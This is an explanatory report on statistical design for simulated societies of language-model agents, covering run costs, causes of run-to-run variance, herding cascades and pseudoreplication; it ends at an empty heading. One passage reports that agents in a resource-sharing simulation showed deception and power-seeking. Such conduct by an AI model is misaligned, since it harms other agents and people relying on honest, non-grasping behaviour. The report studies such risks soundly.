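# Run-to-run variance and statistical design in simulated AI agent societies

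## Simulated agent societies and the claims drawn from them

An agent society simulation is a program in which several language-model agents interact over many steps in a shared environment, such as a town, a market, an online forum or a set of workplaces. Researchers build these simulations to learn how populations of AI agents behave, and some use them as a stand-in for human populations. A typical study changes one thing, such as the model behind the agents, and compares how the society turns out.

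Statistics is needed because two runs of the same program from the same starting point can end differently by chance, so a single run shows only one possible history. Each run also takes time and money, and many studies use only a few runs or one.

### From language model to simulated town

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it keeps no record of earlier requests and can take no action other than writing. To build an agent, a developer wraps the model in software, usually called a harness, that adds memory and the ability to take other actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model plus its harness.

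The harness assembles the prompt, the text sent to the model, which describes the character, what is happening nearby and the available actions. It turns the model's answer into an action in the environment and feeds the result back. It also keeps a memory outside the model, usually a dated log of what the agent has perceived and done, and provides tools, which are functions the agent can call by name, such as "send a message" or "go to the library".

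A teaching exercise in the same textbook illustrates a single step. Three agents share a café, and each step represents ten seconds of simulated time. The harness first describes the surroundings to the agent, including what the other two are doing. It then searches the agent's log for relevant past events, asks the model what the agent should do next, and carries out the response. Every few simulated hours, it also has the model condense recent memories into more general conclusions, which are added to the log. All of these stages involve calls to the model.

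The agents form a society because each agent's output is input for the others. For example, a café manager's remark is recorded in a barista's log and can be included in the prompt for one of her actions hours later.

In this report, a run is one execution of a simulation from start to finish. A condition is one setting of whatever the experimenter varies, so a study that compares two models has two conditions, each with one or more runs.

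This kind of simulation dates to *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, Morris and colleagues ran 25 agents for two simulated days in a small game-like town called Smallville. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, twelve others had heard about it through the agents' conversations, and five of them came to the party at the café.

Simulations have since grown in both population and length. Among the larger ones that van Duijn and colleagues survey, Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft, AgentSociety ran more than 10,000 in a simulated city, and OASIS can model up to a million users of a social media platform, though not every action in it involves a call to a model. *APS* (2026), which proposes a shortcut for very large populations, lists for comparison a full simulation of ten million agents with only eight model calls per agent.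 Other teams run small populations for longer. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) followed ten simulated people through 60 days of work and home life, with six time slots a day, and recorded 3,600 actions.

### Why safety researchers run them

Developers mostly test models one at a time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why this leaves a gap for models that will work among other agents. Agents that each pass their own evaluation can still fail together because of how they interact. Such a failure may also need time to appear, spread and grow, so a question-and-answer test is unlikely to catch it. The report proposes putting all the agents in a closed environment, in the configuration planned for deployment, and letting them interact over many rounds.

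*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". Its reasoning is that an agent's decisions depend on its memory of the messages it has received and the changes it has seen, so its behaviour after several rounds may bear little resemblance to its behaviour at the start. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the risks from many agents are distinct from those of a single agent and have been studied too little.

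*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the values of individual agents determine what happens to a group. Its simulated community has twenty-five agents, all running on GPT-4o, that share three factories. A factory with too few workers produces almost nothing, and one with too many has to split its output into small portions. Each agent must consume about one unit of resources a day, and the program removes any agent that cannot. Agents can exchange messages, give resources away, or attack one another and take what the loser had.

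The researchers then added a sentence or two to every agent's prompt to strengthen or weaken one of ten human values, and tracked population size. The population soon collapsed when they weakened benevolence or security, and it stayed low when they strengthened power or stimulation. Changes to conformity made hardly any difference. The researchers also found deception and power-seeking in the agents' behaviour.

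Safety researchers hope for findings like this one, which links a small change in each agent to the survival of the whole group and could not have come from a test of one agent. It rests on three runs for each value condition. One collapse is enough to show that such a community can collapse, but three runs per condition provide little evidence about how often collapse happens, which is what matters for the claim that communities collapse more readily under one prompt than under another.

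Additional runs cannot resolve some doubts about simulated societies. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when agents settle on a norm, it is hard to tell whether the norm grew out of their interaction or came directly from the human writing on which the model was trained. Reid and colleagues note a wide gap between the simplified worlds that researchers can simulate and the settings in which agents will operate. Additional runs make a simulation's results more precise but do not narrow this gap.

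### Why runs are few

Long before language models existed, social scientists simulated societies with agents that followed a few hand-written rules. An ordinary computer can run such a model thousands of times. In the newer simulations, each decision needs at least one call to a large model, and providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Memory adds to the cost because the log extracts in each prompt also count as tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 96% of the tokens were input.

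| Simulation | Agents | Length | Cost or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville, Park and colleagues | 25 | 2 simulated days | thousands of dollars, several days |
| Concordia framework, Gong and colleagues | 10 | 7 simulated days | about $103, 10 hours |
| E2Sim framework, Gong and colleagues | 10 | 7 simulated days | about $7, 71 minutes |
| Average run, Zhang and colleagues | 25 at the start | 46 steps | 3,660 calls, 4.2 million tokens |
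| Full simulation listed in *APS* | 100,000 | 8 calls per agent | about $60, 15 hours |
| Full simulation listed in *APS* | 10 million | 8 calls per agent | 80 million calls, 9.6 days |

The two rows from Gong and colleagues start from the same scenario, so the fifteenfold difference in price comes from the software and not from the size of the town. Comparing two models with twenty runs each would cost about $4,100 with Concordia and about $270 with E2Sim. The forty runs would take seventeen days with Concordia and two days with E2Sim if done one after another, and running several at once would reduce the time but not the cost.

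A low price per run does not necessarily lead to more runs. Gong and colleagues ran each method in their 60-day comparison once, and they state that the result includes no estimate of variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues completed 312 runs, with 1.14 million calls and 1.32 billion tokens, but divided them among many values, several levels of prevalence and some exploratory work. Dividing a large total this way can leave only three runs per condition.

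Reid and colleagues note that the same starting state will not always lead to the same outcome, so evaluators need repeated runs, which can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

### A town of ten agents

The calculations use a fictional town with invented numbers. It has ten agents and runs for fifteen days, about the same size and length as the real-time simulation in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). An agent that runs out of energy stops being active. A run counts as survival if at least one agent is still active at the end, and as collapse otherwise. Model A drives all ten agents in one condition, and model B drives all ten in the other. The starting state, prompts and rules are the same in both.

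Suppose that ten runs with model A end with these numbers of active agents, in ascending order:

0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of runs, or 60 / 10 = 6 agents. It leaves out a lot about the town, including that two of the runs ended with no agents.

The *standard deviation* measures how far runs typically lie from their mean. The squared differences between each result and the mean add up to 108. Dividing this by one less than the number of runs gives the variance, 108 / 9 = 12, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, about 3.5 agents. Because all ten runs belong to the same condition and differ only by chance, this spread is the run-to-run variance of the outcome.

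The *standard error* estimates how much the mean would typically vary if other teams repeated the whole study with ten fresh runs each. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3.5 / 3.2, or about 1.1 agents. People often confuse the two quantities, but only the standard error shrinks as runs are added. With forty runs instead of ten, it would fall by half, to about 0.55. The standard deviation would stay near 3.5, because extra runs do not make the town more predictable.

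A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. For ten runs, the usual 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 3.5 to 8.5 agents. If many teams ran such studies and computed their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, which is the average that an endless series of runs would settle on. The calculation assumes the mean follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for ten results that include two zeros.

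The same ideas apply to collapse if each run is scored 1 when the town collapses and 0 when it survives. The mean score is then the collapse rate, which for model A is two in ten, or 20%. The standard exact method for proportions gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%, so these ten runs are consistent with a model whose towns hardly ever collapse or one whose towns collapse more than half the time.

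Now suppose that model B's town collapses in six runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for model A. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same collapse rate. To picture this, suppose the twenty outcomes are written on cards, eight marked "collapse" and twelve marked "survival", which are then shuffled and dealt into two piles of ten. About 17% of deals split the collapses two against six or more unevenly, in either direction, so p = 0.17. This is well above 0.05, the conventional threshold below which researchers call a result statistically significant. The 0.17 is not the probability that the models are equally safe, because the calculation assumes that their collapse rates are equal.

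*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true collapse rates are 20% for model A and 60% for model B, a study with ten runs per model, analysed with the card-dealing test, would reach p below 0.05 only about 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time, the team would find no significant difference even though model B collapses three times as often, and a reader who took that result as evidence of equal safety would be wrong.

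## Why two runs from the same start end differently

All ten runs of model A's town began from the same state, with the same prompts and rules, and ended with anywhere from zero to ten active agents. For this to happen, something must first make the runs differ, and that difference must then last or grow over fifteen simulated days. Almost any simulation with language models produces many small initial differences. Whether they change the outcome depends mostly on how the agents affect one another.

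### Where the first difference comes from

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one at random, with likelier tokens weighted more heavily. The temperature setting controls the weights. At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more, and at temperature 0 the sampler always takes the likeliest one. Suppose a hungry agent in the town starts its answer with "work" 70% of the time and "beg" 30% of the time. In about three runs out of ten, it spends the morning begging at a neighbour's door, and both agents' logs record a conversation that doesn't happen in the other seven.

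The random numbers in a simulation come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. In older simulations with hand-written rules, fixing the seed usually fixes the whole run. With a language model it often does not, because the seed fixes only the numbers the sampler draws, and the probabilities it applies them to can still change from run to run.

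Two runs from the same start can end differently because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model needs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. This is because servers process several requests together, in a batch, to make full use of their graphics processors (GPUs), and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes.

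*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, two processor units add one pair each and then combine the results, (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, a single unit adds all four numbers in sequence, ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits. For most tokens the difference is far too small to matter, but when the top two candidates are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, so the output can vary even at temperature 0.

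Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them placed his birth in Queens, New York, and the other 8 in New York City.

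The engineers also reject the common explanation that results differ because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time. The same batch gives the same answer, but a user cannot control which other users' requests share the batch. The problem remains on a private server because the simulation's own agents fill the batches, and their requests arrive at slightly different times in each run.

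Timing can also affect the town directly. Harnesses often send the calls for several agents at once. If the harness carries out each action as soon as the reply arrives, a few milliseconds of network delay can decide which of two agents gets the last loaf of bread. And if all the agents share one stream of random numbers, a longer reply from one agent uses up more numbers and shifts the draws for every agent after it, even when the seed is the same. A designer can prevent both problems by waiting for all the replies, applying the actions in a set order and giving each agent its own seed, but each step then takes as long as its slowest reply.

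Live external data is harder to control. If agents search the web or check prices, the results can change from day to day, and no model setting can prevent that. A researcher can record the responses and replay them in later runs, but this works only while the agents make the same queries. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation even for a single agent, but does not measure how much each contributes.

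### What deterministic inference offers

Engineers can now remove the numerical source of differences between runs, most directly by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts that Thinking Machines Lab generated were identical.

A seed can then make sampling repeatable above temperature 0 as well. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how this works in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Each request carries its own seed, and the sampler computes its random numbers from that seed, so the same input and seed give the same token regardless of what else is in the batch.

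Deterministic kernels are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with a better one. LMSYS brought the average slowdown to about 34%, at that time only for smaller models of a simple type on one or two GPUs. The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to switch to the slower kernels, and the number of tokens per second fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

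Newer methods try to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks every token against a deterministic computation and corrects any that differ. *MarginGate* (2026) proposes checking only the tokens where the leading candidates are close enough for a rounding difference to swap them. Zhao and colleagues instead keep batch sizes constant by processing each new prompt alone and padding the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size during token generation. In one of their measurements, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. Their method works on large models such as DeepSeek-V3, but it guarantees identical results only for one combination of hardware, kernel versions and division of the model across GPUs.

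To use any of these methods, a research team has to run the model itself or find a provider that supports them. With an ordinary hosted model, the provider decides how to batch requests and may also replace the model between runs.

Deterministic inference is useful for finding bugs because a researcher can replay the exact run in which the town collapsed. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It does not make collapse rates easier to estimate, because runs with different seeds vary as much as before. Ten runs with the same seed are identical, so they count as one observation. At a 34% slowdown, thirty deterministic runs take about as much computing time as forty ordinary ones, so a team that wants to estimate a rate will usually do better with ordinary inference and more runs.

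### How far a single agent strays

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these small differences matter for a single agent working alone. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on the full benchmark, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of one agent's attempt at one task.

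The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who runs an old and a new agent once each could therefore see a gain of two or three points even if the new agent is no better.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variance between runs. For the model Qwen3-32B in the simpler of the two harnesses, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Temperature 0 can also weaken the agent. In the same harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0.

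The trajectories always diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B made two attempts at temperature 0 to change a feature of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

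Such reversals are common. DeepSWE-preview in the other harness solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on 15.5%, so it both succeeded and failed on about 37%. Yet its total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because a lucky attempt at one task doesn't affect the next, and good and bad luck largely cancel over 500 tasks.

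Agents in a society are not separate in this way. If one agent in the town happens to find food and tells the others, the news enters nine other prompts. Adding more agents therefore doesn't necessarily average out the effects of chance, and can amplify them.

### How interaction amplifies small differences

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how large the effect can be. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw is like an agent copying the choice of a randomly chosen predecessor.

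The first draw is red or blue with equal probability. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues also have probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. Each sequence with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing k reds is the product of the two expressions, 1/(n + 1).

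Over a long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across runs, so a final share near 5% is as likely as one near 50% or 95%. The standard deviation of the final share is 1/√12, or about 0.29.

Someone who sees only one run would not suspect this. Suppose that 1,000 draws have produced 700 reds. Each new ball now changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the urn looks stable. Treating the draws as 1,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 73%. But a fresh urn would settle inside that interval only about 6% of the time. Extending the run narrows the interval, so a fresh urn would be even less likely to settle inside it.

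Most of the variance in the final share comes from the first few draws, and the first 30 account for 30/32 of it, or about 94%.

Real agents also have preferences of their own. To imitate this, suppose each new ball has a one-in-ten chance of getting its colour from a fair coin instead of the urn. Every run now eventually approaches an even split, because the coin keeps pulling the share back towards one half. The pull is so slow that, on average, the distance from one half halves only when the number of balls grows about a thousandfold. After 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the share between runs is still about 0.18, so a society that would eventually approach an even split can look like one that never will.

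### Parallel worlds of language-model agents

Studying this kind of copying in a real population requires several societies that start out the same. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created them with human volunteers in an experiment called Music Lab. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some were in an "independent" world and saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were in one of eight separate worlds that showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Different songs became popular in different worlds, and early leaders tended to stay ahead.

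Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from its training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short description of a person's age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It read all 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Then the next agent took its turn.

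Each of 13 models populated 17 worlds, for a total of 168,480 agents. In each model's one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, and every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these were weak-influence worlds, which listed the songs in random order, and eight were strong-influence worlds, which listed the most recommended songs first.

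The main measure is unpredictability, which Hashemi and colleagues took over from Music Lab. A song's market share p is its share of all the recommendations in one world. For each song i, they took the difference in market share between two worlds j and k, ignored the sign, and averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds:

u(i) = average over all pairs of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

The unpredictability U of the whole condition is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs. If a song had shares of 2%, 3% and 10% in three worlds, the differences between worlds would be 1, 7 and 8 percentage points, and its u(i) would be their average, 5.3 points.

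Even without any copying, two worlds of 720 agents would differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the researchers randomly split the 1,440 independent agents into two halves 1,000 times and averaged the same measure across the splits. One independent world is enough for this, because its agents never see one another's choices.

Unpredictability was close to zero for every model in the independent condition and rose for all 13 in both influence conditions. Ordering the list by popularity raised it further for 12 of them. Worlds were nearly twice as unpredictable with models that do not reason at length before answering as with models that do. In the strong-influence condition, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the non-reasoning models did not reduce unpredictability overall. This suggests that feedback through the counts matters more than the randomness in each agent's choice.

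The agents' choices also moved away from what they preferred on their own. Hashemi and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the market shares in an influence world match those in the independent world and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

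All 13 models were more unpredictable than humans under weak influence. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than humans. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be less susceptible, and the researchers expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to fall as models improve.

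They then tested directly how much the first agents mattered. Within each influence world, they correlated the songs' market shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents. For comparison, they correlated the songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world, where shares reflect a song's own appeal. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

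| Population | Own appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Own appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents are about 4% of a world's population. For all 13 models, their choices predicted the later shares better than the songs' own appeal did under strong influence, and the same was true under weak influence for every model except GPT-5. The small model Gemma 3 4B behaved almost exactly like the Pólya urn, where the corresponding correlation is 0.97. Among humans, the early choices predicted the later shares better than appeal did only when popular songs also came first on the list.

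People also recovered from a bad start better than the language models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. In Music Lab, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. For the language models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The modified urn is a reason for caution, since slow correction is hard to see in a short run, and Hashemi and colleagues also say that longer sequences might still correct.

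The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also tended to choose songs near the top of a list whatever the order, and most of the models did not. The comparison between a model's independent and influence worlds is much cleaner, because the songs, the instructions and the method of creating the agents stayed the same. It shows that a population can be highly predictable when its members decide alone but unpredictable once they see one another's choices. These agents acted only once and never talked to each other, so the effect could be quite different in size in a town where agents have conversations and memories.

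### When the overall pattern repeats

Interaction between agents does not always make runs diverge. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026), 22 simulated cars drive around a 230-metre circular road. A language model adjusts each car's target speed every half second, and a conventional program steps in to prevent collisions. All the cars have the same instructions, and each run lasts 300 simulated seconds.

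The details vary a good deal from run to run. Qi and Guan found that none of the 22 cars kept the same average tendency to speed up or slow down across five runs. This evidence is limited because the logs they used cover only the first 2 to 22 seconds. Also, if each car's tendency in each run were a coin toss, one or two cars would be expected to keep theirs by luck, and there would be about a 24% chance that none did. Still, the result rules out most cars having a stable driving style of their own.

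The traffic as a whole behaved almost identically in all three runs. Stop-and-go waves formed, and the average speed was 5.44 metres per second, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 across runs. A fleet that used only the conventional program drove smoothly at 7.81 metres per second. The road limits how much the runs can differ, because a car that brakes forces the one behind it to brake too, whichever car starts. Different small events therefore lead to the same kind of traffic jam.

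In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving far from where it had begun, and separate runs stayed fairly close to one another in meaning. When the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was raised from 0 to 2 in shorter runs with the model Phi-4, the vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the average distance in meaning between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Three runs give only three pairs to compare, so these distance estimates are imprecise, but they show that variety in wording is a poor guide to variety in outcomes.

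The ten-agent town could behave this way too. If its food supply cannot sustain even one agent for fifteen days, every run ends in collapse, so the collapse rate has no run-to-run variance. Which agent drops out first and what the others say about it may still differ, and a study of friendships in the same town might need dozens of runs.

Even a single outcome in one system can vary from run to run under some conditions but not others. Qi and Guan also mixed cars driven by the language model with cars driven by the conventional program. With two language-model cars among the 22, traffic flowed freely in all three runs, and with six it jammed in all ten. With five, it flowed freely in 5 of 11 runs and jammed in the other 6. Average speeds were above 7.88 metres per second in the free runs and below 7.53 in the jammed ones, so the mean over all eleven could easily be a speed that no run had.

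A researcher therefore has to measure run-to-run variance for each system and each outcome, by repeating runs in the conditions the study will compare. An estimate taken from a different setup can be badly wrong. Qi and Guan found a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second when the language model drove the whole fleet, but with five language-model cars, the gap between free and jammed traffic alone implies at least 0.18, more than three times as much.

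## Stating the claim and choosing what counts as one observation

Run-to-run variance depends on the outcome being measured, so designing a study starts with writing down the claim it is meant to support. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, recommends doing this before the first run and wording the claim so that the results could contradict it. "Model B's towns are less stable" is too vague because stability could mean many things, so a study could instead claim that "Model B's town collapses in a larger share of runs than model A's." Krishnamachari also recommends choosing one main outcome in advance, because a team that measures many outcomes could otherwise emphasise whichever looks best.

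### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about agent societies take one of five forms, and each calls for a different calculation.

| Claim | Example in the ten-agent town | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | Model A's town can collapse | One confirmed run |
| It happens at some rate | Model A's town collapses in about 20% of runs | A confidence interval for a proportion |
| It happens more under one condition | Model B's town collapses more often than model A's | A test of the difference, with a power calculation beforehand |
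| A named mechanism causes it | Model B's town collapses because its agents steal food | A comparison with runs in which agents cannot steal |
| It does not happen, or is rarer than some limit | Model A's town collapses in fewer than 1% of runs | An upper bound on the rate |

One collapse is enough to show that a collapse can happen, once the researchers have checked the log for faults, such as a server error that stopped the agents from eating. A set of runs with no collapse is much weaker evidence that the society is safe. If the true collapse rate is 5% per run, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will include no collapse. No number of runs can prove that a collapse never happens, so a claim of safety has to state an upper limit on the collapse rate, and many runs are needed to support a low limit.

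Claims about mechanisms need to be tested with an intervention. Suppose that model B's agents steal a lot, and that the towns with the most thefts collapse most often. Theft may cause the collapses, but a food shortage could cause both. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern alone does not show which rule produced it. The paper relies instead on changing the proposed cause and measuring the effect. It also checks whether the effect holds across models and wordings, and whether the agents' recorded behaviour follows the proposed order of events. In the town example, the researchers would disable the "steal" action and see whether model B's collapse rate falls. They would also check whether the thefts come before the hunger they supposedly cause.

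Testing whether theft explains the difference between the models takes more runs than testing whether the models differ. Each model must run both with and without theft, which makes four conditions, and the result is the change in the gap between the models. This result combines the random error of four averages instead of two. If the variance is similar across conditions, matching the precision of a simple comparison takes twice as many runs per condition, or four times as many in total.

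### Why the run is normally the unit of analysis

All these claims, except the claim that something can happen, need a count of independent observations. The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher counts as one observation. Ten runs of the town contain 100 agents and, if the program records each agent every hour for fifteen days, 36,000 rows of data. A researcher could report a sample size of 10, 100 or 36,000.

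Krishnamachari's rule is to find the level at which the experiment draws new random conditions. In one of the tutorial's examples, a student simulates a million data packets in a single run of a computer network and reports a sample of one million. The student has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. In an agent society, only a new run draws new random conditions. Agents in the same run share a food supply, hear the same news and respond to one another, so an early accident can affect all of them. A thousand agents in one run therefore count as one observation, just as a thousand draws from one Pólya urn give only one final share.

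In the ten runs with model A, 60 of the 100 agents were still active at the end. If the agents were independent, the standard error of this 60% would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 50% to 70%. Calculated from the ten run totals, the standard error is 11 points and the interval extends from about 35% to 85%. Treating each agent as one observation makes the study look as precise as one with five times as many runs.

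Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named this mistake pseudoreplication and defined it as using statistical tests for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not repeated the treatments, or when the repeats are not independent. A typical case is a study of fish growth with one warm tank and one cold tank. The researcher may be interested in individual fish, but the temperature applies to a whole tank, and anything else that happens to that tank affects all its fish. Measuring more fish from the same two tanks therefore does not repeat the temperature treatment.

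Hurlbert calculated false-alarm rates for a hypothetical field whose two halves have slightly different beetle densities, 52 and 50 per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares samples from the two halves. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate is 6% with 3 samples per half, 16% with 30 and 88% with 300. More samples make the test more likely to detect the difference in density, which has nothing to do with the herbicide. If the researcher instead chooses at random which of many small plots to spray, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Similarly, when each model is tested in only one town, adding agents makes it easier to mistake a chance difference between the towns for a difference between the models.

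Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found the mistake in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Separate runs are not always independent either. Hurlbert warns that several tanks connected to one filter do not count as separate replicates, because a single fault can affect them all. Simulation runs have the same problem if they write to a shared memory database or reuse one another's stored model replies.

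### How much related agents are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it for agents that repeat a set of tasks, where ρ is the share of total variance between tasks. For a simulated society, ρ is the share between runs. It is 0 if two agents from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run have the same outcome.

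The effect on precision follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose a run has m agents, each with an outcome of variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their total contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by m gives the mean, and dividing its variance by m² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula for related human ratings. For independent agents, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of observations.

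With 8 agents and ρ = 0.13, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.13, or about 1.9, so the eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, which leaves only about 20 effective observations. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a plot, but it greatly reduces the effective sample size when the population is large.

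Adding more agents to that run would achieve almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. A run with 361 agents already has 19. For the ten towns with model A, the standard estimate of ρ is about 0.42, which gives a design effect of about 4.8, close to the fivefold difference calculated above.

A figure of 20 effective observations means that the average over the 1,000 agents is as precise as an average over 20 agents from 20 different worlds. It does not allow a researcher to test a hypothesis with one run, because calculating the figure requires ρ, and estimating ρ requires several runs. For an outcome that belongs to the whole town, such as collapse, every agent in a run has the same value, so ρ is 1, the design effect equals the number of agents, and each run counts as one observation.

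The formula favours many small runs over a few large ones. At ρ = 0.05, ten runs of 100 agents are worth about 168 independent agents, compared with 20 for one run of 1,000. But a smaller town may have a different value of ρ and may not show the phenomenon being studied. Ecologists have argued over a similar choice. In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) argues that an appropriate scale must always take priority over replication. Hurlbert had already accepted unrepeated experiments on whole lakes and other very large systems, and objected only to presenting their results with statistical tests that require repeats. A team that can run only one city of 10,000 agents can therefore still publish a useful description of it, but cannot use a p-value to compare it with another city.

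### A test with identical agents

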